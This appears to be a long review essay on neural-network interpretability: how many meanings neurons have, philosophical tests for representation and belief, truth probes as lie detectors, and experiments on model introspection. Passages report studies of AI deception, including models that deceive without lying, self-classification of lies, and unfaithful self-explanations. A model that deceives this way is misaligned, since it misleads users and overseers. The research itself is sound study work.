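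Cammarata helped create the theory he now rejects. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made the neuron for cats and cars famous, and started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically. His employer, Goodfire, benefits if neural networks turn out to be easy to understand. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that it held talks with OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership, during which Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

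The neuron is 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1. Cammarata looked again at the pictures that activate it for one thing they might all share. He now thinks it detects V shapes, which occur both in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table, the nose of a bullet train and V-shaped flames. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it does not respond to the face of a dobermann or the shell of a snail.

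"V shape" predicts that the neuron will respond to flames and pool tables, while "cat or car" does not, so it is more than a new name for the same responses. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October, and HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* says that the new version describes the neuron as still detecting cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. To test whether the V shape fully explains the neuron's responses, someone could show the network plain V shapes and cats whose faces are equally pointed. If the cats activated the neuron much more strongly, it would be responding to something about cats as well.

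Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover, but he now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. People can check this by following the weights, whatever they think a concept is.

Cammarata's most useful experiment was to retrain the network with changes that engineers have since introduced to help deep networks learn. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but he judges 99–100% of that layer's neurons easily interpretable in the new version, which has the same size and training data. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in small networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger networks had separate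 neurons for different kinds of car. If superposition explained the uninterpretable neurons, one would instead expect small networks to put unrelated things on the same neuron.

This does not refute the results of Elhage and colleagues, whose toy networks packed five contents into two dimensions. Those contents were independent of each other by design, so no broader concept covered them, whereas pictures of different cars have something in common. Even if every neuron had a single meaning, a network could still use overlapping directions elsewhere.

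### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata's estimates attracted the most attention. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Hindustan Times reports that he also looked at a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, and estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. In 2023, he and his colleagues at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the same model's neurons.

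The two figures for GPT-2 XL measure different things. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron, then use it to guess how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of a text. The score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations, and 1.7% of neurons scored above 0.7. That score measures how well an explanation predicts a neuron's activations, whereas Cammarata asked in 2026 how many main jobs a neuron has.

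A neuron can respond to only one kind of thing and still fail the prediction test, or pass that test while responding to two. Imagine a neuron that is fully active for cats (10% of inputs) and for cars (another 10%), and silent otherwise. The explanation "cats or cars" predicts its activity perfectly and scores 1, although cats and cars are different things. Now imagine a neuron that responds only to V shapes, which occur in 20% of inputs, at strength 10 for the sharpest quarter of them and strength 1 for the rest. Predictions based only on whether a V is present have a correlation of about 0.6 with the neuron's activity, so it fails the prediction test even though it responds only to V shapes.

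The explaining tools also improved between 2023 and 2026, so nobody can say how much of the rise comes from the new criterion. Sample size matters less, since with 500 neurons chance would shift the 70% by only about four points either way. The Qwen figure also differs because it counts poles. A neuron that responds to one thing when positive and to something unrelated when negative has two clean poles, even though it has two meanings. In a sympathetic review, *I Can See Everything*, thezvi also warns that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison.

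Cammarata admits most of this. In a note he says the share depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what one views as "one thing". A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He doesn't think a single score is very important, but he kept one because early readers felt lost without it.

### What makes several jobs one job

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic.

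Whether he is right depends on what counts as uniting a neuron's responses. The following cases differ in what unites the responses, and the last case comes from a later study.

| Neuron | What activates it | What the cases have in common |
|---|---|---|
| 4e:55 in InceptionV1 | cat faces, car fronts, pool table corners | a shape in the picture |
| A neuron in a language model | "iy", "diy", "do it yourself" | how the neuron developed in training |
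| A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B | a password cracker called John the Ripper, the author of the fourth Gospel | the word "John", which the neuron makes more likely |

Anyone who requires all the inputs to share a property will probably accept the V shape as one concept but should reject the "diy" neuron. Cammarata says that this neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the letters "iy". He calls the pattern recursive generalisation and compares it to a branch that grows smaller branches. Each step is reasonable, but the first and last cases have nothing in common. Wittgenstein thought that many ordinary concepts are like this. Board games resemble card games and card games resemble ball games, but he saw no property that makes them all games.

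A standard that accepts such chains needs a limit, because enough steps can connect any two things. Nanda's objection is strongest here. A researcher could test how permissive the standard is by mixing the inputs of two unrelated neurons and asking auditors who don't know about the mixing whether the result has one main job. The 90% figure would mean little if they often said yes, but it would be impressive if they almost never did, even without an agreed definition of a concept.

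Too strict a standard also causes problems, because the auditor may lack the relevant concept. A comment on the blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical detector whose reading rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. Both raise entropy, but someone who has never heard of entropy would call the detector polysemantic. Cammarata makes the same point when he calls polysemanticity "more a claim about the observer than the neuron". He found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on Base64 web addresses, which seemed arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found more words with "pr".

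Cammarata thinks that how many meanings a neuron has matters much less than why they share it. The second question is at least partly factual, because researchers can save copies of a model during training and see whether a neuron's new responses start close to its old ones or appear in unrelated places. Nanda could therefore be right that many neurons have several meanings even if Cammarata is also right that the network does not group them arbitrarily.

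### Functions instead of concepts

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, on 10 November 2026. They concede that calling a neuron monosemantic or polysemantic can depend on what one takes to be a single concept, so they mainly count each neuron's "modes" instead. To identify these, they trace which earlier neurons activate the neuron and how later ones use its output, then group the cases that work alike. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons have either a single mode or one that matters overwhelmingly more than the others. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

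Other people can apply their definition without deciding whether cats and cars belong together, but they still have to judge how similar two patterns must be to count as one mode. So Tigges and colleagues also checked whether short descriptions of neurons are useful. Given a description, a model could tell texts that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since a vague description of the topic might be enough to pass it. In a harder test, they replaced the neuron's strong activations with guesses based on the description, which undid 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. They could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads).

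Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. Both worked at Anthropic, Shone as a fellow, so their support for neurons comes from outside Goodfire. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Their example is the "John" neuron in the table. An automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention John, but in both cases the neuron contributes that name. It has two meanings if we count by its inputs and one if we count by its output, and no further experiment could show which count is correct.

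Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent something related to the fact. Readable neurons therefore don't guarantee a short explanation. Nanda similarly worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture, according to *Hindustan Times*. A neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a dangerous plan when it fires together with one for socks. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). This is compatible with the 90% figure, because researchers can recognise what nearly every neuron responds to without knowing what the neurons do in combination.

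The size of those combinations is easier to measure. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the parts of their model that switch on for particular words, and its prediction error rose by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on added error to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model must keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number matters more than the share to someone who has to read the explanation.

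inneratom-ai found another reason for caution about such models, which send each token to a few "experts", or groups of neurons. In two of them, the neurons seemed to respond to very few kinds of token. But when inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity may thus come from the sorting, much as a doctor in a skin clinic sees few broken legs. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, or tested Cammarata's 90%, though a study of the latter is planned.

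testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly to anticipate how models will behave in new situations. A neuron's label may be accurate for the texts that someone has checked and fail on others. The texts that Tigges and colleagues wrote go some way towards answering this, since they activate neurons beyond the usual range. But people who already have a description will write texts that fit it, and an unsuspected second job is most likely to appear in texts that don't.

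### Which questions experiments can answer

The participants agree on more of the results than readers might expect from the argument over "clean" networks. Only some questions require them to agree on what counts as one concept.

| Question | Does the answer depend on what counts as one concept? |
|---|---|
| Does any later neuron read the supposed mixture of car and dogs? | No |
| Does 4e:55 respond to V shapes that are neither cats nor cars? | No |
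| How many neurons must a model keep for each token? | No |
| Do small networks merge related things or unrelated ones? | Partly, because someone has to measure relatedness |
| How many functions does a neuron have in its circuits? | Less than before, but someone has to say when two circuits are alike |
| What share of neurons has one meaning? | Yes |

Experiments have shown that what an SAE finds is not the definitive list of a network's features, and they have cast doubt on the claim that the best-known polysemantic neuron was an arbitrary mixture. They have not determined whether features are neurons, directions or something else, and some of the remaining disagreement would persist however much data researchers collected. Philosophical pluralists have offered an interpretation of the SAE results but have not yet supplied an experiment that would distinguish their view from its rival.

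The mistake about 4e:55, if it was one, came from the unexamined assumption that "cat" and "car" are natural concepts and "V shape" is not. Conceptual analysis could easily have exposed this assumption, and the comment about entropy nearly did, but it made no difference at the time. Cammarata says he had seen the pictures hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what they had in common.

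## Criteria for representation, belief and introspection turned into experiments

Knowing what activates a neuron does not settle whether the network represents that thing, or whether a network can believe something or notice its own internal states. Philosophers of mind have long discussed the conditions for representation, belief and introspection. Since 2023, some of them have turned these conditions into tests for language models, and a few have run the tests themselves.

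### Information, use and error

If BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, a researcher might suggest that it represented the noun "waltzes" as a verb. Harding (2023) points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that we can't check this explanation without knowing what it would mean for BERT to represent a word as a verb. She gives a test for each of three criteria for representation that many philosophers of cognitive science accept.

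| Criterion | What it requires | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations carry information about the property | A probe predicts the property from activations outside its training data |
| Use | The system uses this information for its task | Changing the activations so that probes become less certain makes the output worse, in the way one would expect |
| Misrepresentation | The activations can be wrong about the property | Changing them so that probes give the true answer improves a wrong output |

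For the first test, let H(Z) be the uncertainty about a property Z before anyone looks at the activations h, and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the information that h carries about Z. A probe's average loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

If half of a bank's applicants are over forty, and Z is whether an applicant is over forty, the entropy H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe that predicts Z from the activations with an average loss of 0.7 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.3 bits of information about age.

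Activations pass this test easily. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), under a very mild assumption, BERT's activations contain as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself does. A good enough probe could therefore recover from the activations anything a reader could work out from the sentence. This makes the criterion of use much more important.

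In an example that Harding credits to a referee, a model reads "the man with the children" and gives "is" a 99% probability of coming next and "are" 1%. A researcher then makes the activations less informative about whether the subject is singular. If the model now gives each verb 50%, it was using that information. If it instead gives "was" 99%, its output may be worse, but the change is no evidence that it was using the information, because "was" is also singular.

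To test for misrepresentation, the researcher would change BERT's activations until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. BERT should then give a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical. If it doesn't, a mistake about "waltzes" in that part of the network does not explain the error.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this last criterion, arguing that a test for representation need not include it because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. That may be right about the definition, but an engineer who wants to know why BERT failed could still use Harding's test.

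### How deleting one property can damage another

Harding also uses her criteria to object to iterative null-space projection, a method Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2020. A researcher trains a linear probe for a property and removes from the activations everything the probe relies on. The researcher repeats both steps on what is left until linear probes can no longer detect the property. If the model then gets worse at its task, the researcher concludes that it was using the property.

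However, this can damage other properties. Suppose a layer has two neurons. One probe uses only the first neuron's activation to predict whether the subject is singular. Another uses 0.6 times the first neuron's activation plus 0.8 times the second's to predict which noun is the subject. The sign of each score gives the probe's answer.

| | Activations | Singular or plural | Which noun is the subject |
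|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, −0.5) | 2 | 0.8 |
| After null-space projection | (0, −0.5) | 0 | −0.4 |
| After a change that spares the other probe | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |

The projection removes the information about number, as intended, but it also reverses the other probe's answer. If the model now picks the wrong verb, it may have lost information about the number or about the subject, and the experiment can't show which. Harding therefore holds that the method cannot separate a hypothesis about what a network represents from its confounds. The superposition hypothesis predicts that networks represent more properties than they have dimensions, which would make such overlaps unavoidable.

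The method can also miss information, because non-linear probes can still find the property after linear ones fail. Harding nevertheless accepts it as a coarse test of whether the network uses the information. As an improvement, she suggests adjusting the activations step by step, with a penalty for changing the predictions of other probes. This would favour a result like the last row of the table, but the researcher would still have to decide which other properties to protect. If two properties can't be separated, Harding thinks there may be no fact about which of them the network represents.

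She raises a related problem for activation patching. A researcher who patches in activations from a second sentence assumes that the network represented that sentence correctly. But people often study networks because the networks fail on inputs that look easy, so this assumption needs checking too.

Experiments that changed because of these tests are hard to find. Harding proposes the tests without running them, and she concedes that something like her account is already implicit in much interpretability research. Three years earlier, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* had defined probing as estimating information. Elazar and colleagues had also removed information to see whether a model used it, and compared the effect with that of random deletions. Harding's test for misrepresentation seems to be new, since researchers had given misrepresentation little explicit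 attention. Williams and colleagues recommend her paper as a guide to better experiments but do not name any that used its guidance.

### Probes for truth

The debate about belief began with experiments. In "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on a language model's activations for sentences labelled true or false. If a probe could detect what a model believes, people could identify lies by comparing those beliefs with the model's statements.

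Burns and colleagues did without the labels. They took pairs consisting of a sentence s and its negation, and trained a probe p to minimise

[p(s) − (1 − p(not s))]² + min(p(s), p(not s))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a sentence and its negation. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time.

Murray Shanahan argued that a basic language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences, which would make it pointless to look for beliefs in one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves the goal. Evolution favoured people who had more descendants, not people who tracked the truth, yet people do track the truth about some things because it helps. A model might likewise track the truth because this helps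 it predict text. The reply doesn't show that any model does this, only that the training objective doesn't rule it out.

The same two philosophers had already tested both kinds of probe, and in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) they report that the probes failed to generalise in very basic ways. The model was LLaMA 30B, according to their summary, *still no lie detector for llms*. Azaria and Mitchell's datasets contained sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but no negations. On a dataset of common facts, the probes were right over 80% of the time. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. That is about what guessing would achieve, even though they let the probes train on some other negated sentences.

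Burns's probes were also unreliable on sentences containing negations. But Levinstein and Herrmann thought better data would not be enough, because properties other than truth can satisfy the same formula. If a probe gives 1 to every sentence that most Westerners believe and 0 to its negation, both terms of the formula are zero, so the probe gets a perfect score even where most Westerners are wrong. Similarly, a probe trained with Azaria and Mitchell's method may learn "true and easy to check online" instead of "true", because people can only label sentences whose truth they are sure of.

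Marks and Tegmark took up the problem later in 2023. They assembled new datasets of simple statements, including negated ones, and tested whether probes trained on one dataset worked on others. Shifting the model's activations along the direction they found made it treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Williams and colleagues and Herrmann and Levinstein both say that the philosophers' criticism prompted this work. Philosophers have an interest in saying so, but Marks and Tegmark's abstract supports the claim, since it mentions critics who found that earlier probes failed to generalise in basic ways.

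### Four conditions for a belief

Philosophers usually infer people's beliefs from their choices. For example, someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows presumably thinks that rain is more likely. This doesn't work for a language model, which can't receive the dollar and might not care about it. Researchers can, however, see and alter everything inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four conditions for an internal state to count as a belief:

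- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: it respects logic and doesn't depend on wording. If a model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France. It should also have some degree of belief in "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across subjects, such as the sizes of numbers and the locations of cities.
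- Use: the model relies on it in deciding what to output.

Herrmann and Levinstein considered replacing the first condition with a requirement that beliefs be reasonable, since people can have reasonable beliefs that are false. They kept the condition because reasonableness is much harder to test and because they want beliefs to help explain why models succeed. They also cite Donald Davidson's principle of charity, which holds that someone who hears an unknown language has to assume its speakers are mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, to work out what they mean.

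Each condition is too weak alone, as the earlier probes had shown for accuracy and coherence. Researchers can test coherence even when they don't know the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should not be confident both that it is even and that it is odd.

Herrmann and Levinstein say that the conditions come in degrees, and that the better a state meets them, the more helpful it is to call it a belief. This is close to Carnap's explication, because they judge the concept partly by its usefulness. Their account gives researchers no threshold for belief, and no rule for comparing a state that is accurate but incoherent with one that is coherent but often wrong. These gaps are probably acceptable for a research programme, but they are more of a problem for someone who has to decide whether a model lied.

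Recent work continues to find weaknesses in truth probes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) studies coherence by checking whether the directions these probes find stay consistent when a sentence undergoes logical transformations. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) identify three flawed assumptions in existing methods and propose a probe with more than two classes, so it does not have to call every statement true or false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines role-play and spurious correlations, and cites both papers by Levinstein and Herrmann.

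Even a perfect probe for statements a model represents as false would miss some deception, because a speaker can deceive without saying anything false. For example, a car dealer can deceive a buyer by truthfully saying that a car passed its last inspection while keeping quiet about its failing engine. Philosophers have long distinguished lying from deceiving. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) used this distinction to design an experiment on three open-source models and found that some reliably deceive without lying.

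Asking a model whether its own statements are truthful has also proved hard to beat. In 2025, Anthropic had models classify their own statements this way, with an average AUROC of 0.82. This means that the models rated a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful statement 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic also tried truth probing, but its best technique was asking a model it had trained to be honest, which scored 0.88. The philosophers' criticism has made truth probes easier to test but has not yet produced a lie detector.

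### Privileged access

Asking a model about itself is useful only if the model has some way of knowing the answer. Early studies of self-knowledge in language models measured how accurate the models' reports were, but an accurate report does not require introspection. A person can learn from her friends that she is bad-tempered, and a language model could similarly describe itself correctly from the large amount it has read about language models.

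Philosophers use "privileged access" for a way of knowing one's own states that nobody else has, and distinguish it from inference based on evidence that others could also use. In 2023, the philosopher Robert Long proposed experiments to separate the two. Binder and colleagues then trained a second model on a first model's outputs and asked both to predict how the first would behave. The first model predicted its own behaviour better, so it presumably had information about itself that the second had not learned from those outputs.

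This is the clearest link between a philosopher's distinction and an experiment on language models, because Long is one of the resulting paper's nine authors. The measure is imperfect, since the second model might learn poorly from the outputs. The first model could also gain an advantage by running the same calculation it would run on the real task, without observing any of its states. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) also reports a study by Song and colleagues in which some smaller models failed to introspect about their knowledge of language.

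### Injected thoughts

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used interventions to test introspection more directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which first appeared in October 2025, he added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations. He had told the model that someone might inject a "thought" this way, and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes answered yes and named the right concept, such as text in capital letters. It answered yes before the injection had changed its output in any way that could have revealed the concept, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading what it had just written. Lindsey warned that other details in its answers might be invented.

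Lederman, a philosopher, and Mahowald, a linguist, asked whether noticing an injection and knowing its content are the same ability. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The injected pattern is the difference between the activations for a concept and those for neutral text:

v = a(concept) − a(neutral), and h′ = h + αv

Here h is the layer's activations and α sets the strength. The table counts only answers that were coherent enough to grade.

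| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" when there was no injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| "Yes" after an injection, in the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Right concept, in the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, most often "apple". If the models had partial access to the content, one would instead expect their wrong guesses to resemble the injected concept. For example, a model injected with "volcanoes" might guess "fire".

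A model may also guess correctly because adding a concept's pattern makes it more likely to talk about that concept. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by stopping the injection before Qwen began to answer. It said "yes" about as often as before, but mentioned the right concept much less often when they had injected it in the later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the answer than wrong ones. With one layer, the right word appeared after about 43 words on average, and wrong guesses such as "apple" after about 12. The models seem to notice that something is unusual and then guess what it was. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 theory that people often make up explanations of their own mental processes.

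Their controls also cast some doubt on whether the models notice injections. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model, about which it had no evidence, as in itself. They therefore focused on layers where this happened less. Even there, at one setting, 29% of the time it claimed to feel that it had hands, and 16.3% of the time it said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported real injections in the same layers more often than this, so Lederman and Mahowald still think that the models can introspect.

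They have become less sure how. An earlier version of their paper claimed evidence for direct access because the models said "yes" more often about themselves than about another model. But the prompt about the other model was much longer, and when they asked the models about themselves in an equally long prompt, the models said "yes" less often there too. They also found a gap with a short prompt, but think the results depend too much on wording to support a confident verdict.

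Others have found signs that models can also identify what was injected. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model reported 0.3% of the injections. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Its answers also carried more information about which concept was injected, rising from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would give about 3.17 bits if all nine concepts were equally common.

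Lederman and Mahowald reply that this doesn't distinguish a model that recognises the concept from one that the injection has made more likely to mention it. They accept that information about the concept remains in the activations afterwards, but they don't think this shows that the model uses it when it reports on itself. Harding's tests were meant to establish whether a model uses the information in its activations, and neither group has yet established this for self-reports.

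Lederman and Mahowald showed that a correct answer, even a surprising one, is not enough to establish that a model knows the content of what it notices. Williams and colleagues go too far when they say this work showed that Lindsey's results establish noticing but not knowledge of the content, because Lederman and Mahowald tested Qwen and Llama, not Claude, which Lindsey studied.

### Whole thoughts

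In 2025, David Chalmers argued for "propositional interpretability", a project more ambitious than any of these experiments. It would describe a model by its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that Paris is the capital of France or wanting a house to be on fire. Most interpretability methods look for features, and a list containing "Paris", "capital" and "France" doesn't show how the model connects them. A list of features also doesn't distinguish believing that a house is on fire from intending to set it alight. Chalmers's main challenge to researchers is "thought logging", which means recording a model's relevant attitudes as it works.

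Truth probes do a small part of this, because they are supposed to show whether a model treats a given sentence as true. But the researcher chooses that sentence, whereas a thought log would have to include propositions that nobody had thought to test. It would also need to cover desires and intentions. Researchers have trained models to describe their own internal processes in words, which comes closer, since a sentence can express a whole proposition. Someone would still have to check the descriptions against the activations. Williams and colleagues, in a version of their paper that cites work from 2026, still call the question of how models realise such attitudes under-investigated. There is not yet a working method for carrying out Chalmers's proposal.

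### Whether the researchers needed philosophers

A sceptic could say that machine learning researchers would have found all these controls anyway. This is most convincing for representation, where they already had most of them. For belief, Levinstein and Herrmann found the problem with negations by running the probes on sentences containing "not", a test that a computer scientist could have devised and run just as well. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves mention that Farquhar and colleagues made a similar argument against Burns's method in the same year.

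The objection is weaker for introspection. Researchers had measured the accuracy of self-reports without separating privileged access from inference. Long drew that distinction for language models and helped to test it. Someone else might have thought of the comparison with a second model, but they would have been unlikely to do so without first asking what an outsider could know. Others could also have found the error in the belief case, but philosophers were the ones who found it. They probably saved the field some time, though nobody can say how much.

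These criteria draw more on the philosophy of mind and neighbouring fields than on accounts of explanation. Harding used Nicholas Shea's theory of representation, Herrmann and Levinstein used decision theory and Davidson, and Long used the debate about introspection. The tests of whether a model uses information rely on Woodward's idea of an intervention, but nobody had to choose between his account of explanation and Kitcher's to run them. Accounts of explanation may have helped less partly because it is clearer which experiment would test whether a model uses some information than which would test whether something explains the model.

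Philosophical analysis supplied a method before the experiments only for introspection. For belief, it exposed an error in published claims and then supplied a control. For representation, it has so far had little traceable effect. None of the proposed criteria seems to have ruled out a method that later worked. The four conditions for belief might still do so if researchers required all of them to be met from the start, but Herrmann and Levinstein avoided this by making them a matter of degree.

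## Definitions and standards for choosing between explanations

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability by the explanations its researchers look for, in an attempt to settle what counts as an explanation of a network. Tests for representation and belief don't settle that question, or which of two explanations is better.

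### Four conditions

On their definition, an explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability if it is:

- Model-level: it explains how the neural network gets from an input to an output, such as its probabilities for the next word. It does not explain the larger system that picks words from those probabilities, searches the web or combines several models.
- Ontic: it refers to things that exist. "The ether pushed the bottle, which pushed the pen off the desk" fails because there is no ether.
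- Causal-mechanistic: it follows a continuous chain from cause to effect. "The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" fails, while an account of how heated atoms vibrate more and move apart passes.
- Falsifiable: it makes predictions that could turn out to be false.

The causal-mechanistic condition is stricter than Woodward's account, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite in support of it. The outsider who sends the bank invented applications can meet Woodward's standard, but she can't meet the causal-mechanistic condition because she can't see the steps between an application and the bank's decision.

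Applied to four methods, the definition gives these results.

| | Model-level | Ontic | Causal-mechanistic | Falsifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Saliency map | yes | doubtful | no | only with a stated prediction |
| Circuit | yes | yes | mostly | yes |
| A model's account of its own reasoning | no | doubtful | not without further tests | yes |

Probes and saliency maps do not trace the steps from input to output, and tests by Adebayo and colleagues cast doubt on whether every saliency map shows something in the network. An SAE by itself does not trace these steps either, because it lists what is active in one layer rather than giving a causal chain. A model's account of its reasoning is text that the whole system produces, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite evidence that such accounts often misdescribe how the model reached its answer. The circuit of 26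 attention heads in GPT-2 comes closest to tracing the steps, but it omits the layers between the attention layers, so a strict reader would find gaps in it too.

The definition admits some useless explanations. For example, a complete record of every calculation a network performs on an input meets all four conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this record as a valid explanation but a poor one, because it is long and makes nothing clearer.

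Ayonrinde and Jaburi attach no value judgement to the label "mechanistic interpretability", and think it highly plausible that some methods it excludes are useful, such as reading a model's written reasoning and Chalmers's propositional interpretability. They require model-level explanations because the field happened to form around them. Excluding a method does little harm if researchers can still use it under another name, but it could do some if reviewers or funders treated the label as a mark of quality. The definition also leaves out much of what people want explained. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge, whole systems, rather than models alone, act in the world, and groups of models may behave in ways that nobody could explain by studying any one of them.

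To apply the ontic condition, a researcher needs a way to know that the things in her explanation exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the "no miracles" argument, which philosophers use to defend belief in electrons. A theory that makes accurate new predictions is probably roughly true, because otherwise its success would be a miracle. Likewise, an explanation that predicts a network's activations layer by layer probably matches what the network does. But Méloux and colleagues found thousands of conflicting explanations with perfect scores for the same small network, so a wrong explanation can succeed without a miracle. Testing every layer on many inputs would rule out some of these explanations, but nobody knows how many would remain.

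### Explanatory optimism

An explanation could meet every condition and still be incomprehensible if the network relied on concepts that people cannot grasp, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call "alien concepts". Their principle of explanatory optimism is the conjecture that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within a certain "explanatory complexity class". The weaker form is that they can understand most of it. The conjecture allows people as much time, as many memory aids and as good an explanation as they need. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue for it, but they say that disproving the weak form should make researchers consider changing direction.

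A single concept that matters to a model's behaviour but that no explanation could make intelligible would refute the strong form. Refuting the weak form would require showing that such concepts account for most of the behaviour. Failing to understand a network refutes neither form, because someone might later find a better explanation. An appendix makes the conjecture somewhat easier to test by suggesting that the explanation should grow more slowly than the number of weights. Proving that some capable network has no accurate description much shorter than its list of weights would then count against the conjecture. This would be hard to prove, since no general procedure can determine how short a description could be. Nobody has defined the complexity class either, so the conjecture is not yet falsifiable in the way Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations to be. They acknowledge the problem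 and call for a formalisation.

### Explanatory virtues

Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), is about choosing between valid explanations. It starts with two groups that studied networks trained on the same algebraic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms. To choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect "explanatory virtues", which they take to be signs that an explanation is true.

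| Philosophical source | Virtues |
|---|---|
| Bayesian accounts of explanation | fits the observations, rules out many others, is plausible beforehand, accounts for observations jointly |
| Thomas Kuhn | accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity, fruitfulness (success with new observations) |
| Karl Popper and David Deutsch | falsifiability, being hard to vary |
| Hempel and Oppenheim | appeal to general laws |

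Most of these have a formula. For example, an explanation E accounts for observations jointly to the extent that this difference is large:

log P(all observations | E) − Σ log P(each observation | E)

Suppose E says that a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Each toss then has a probability of ½ of landing heads, and the probability of ten heads in a row is also ½. In base 2, the log probability of the run is −1, while the log probabilities of the ten individual tosses sum to −10, so the difference is −1 − (−10), or 9 bits.

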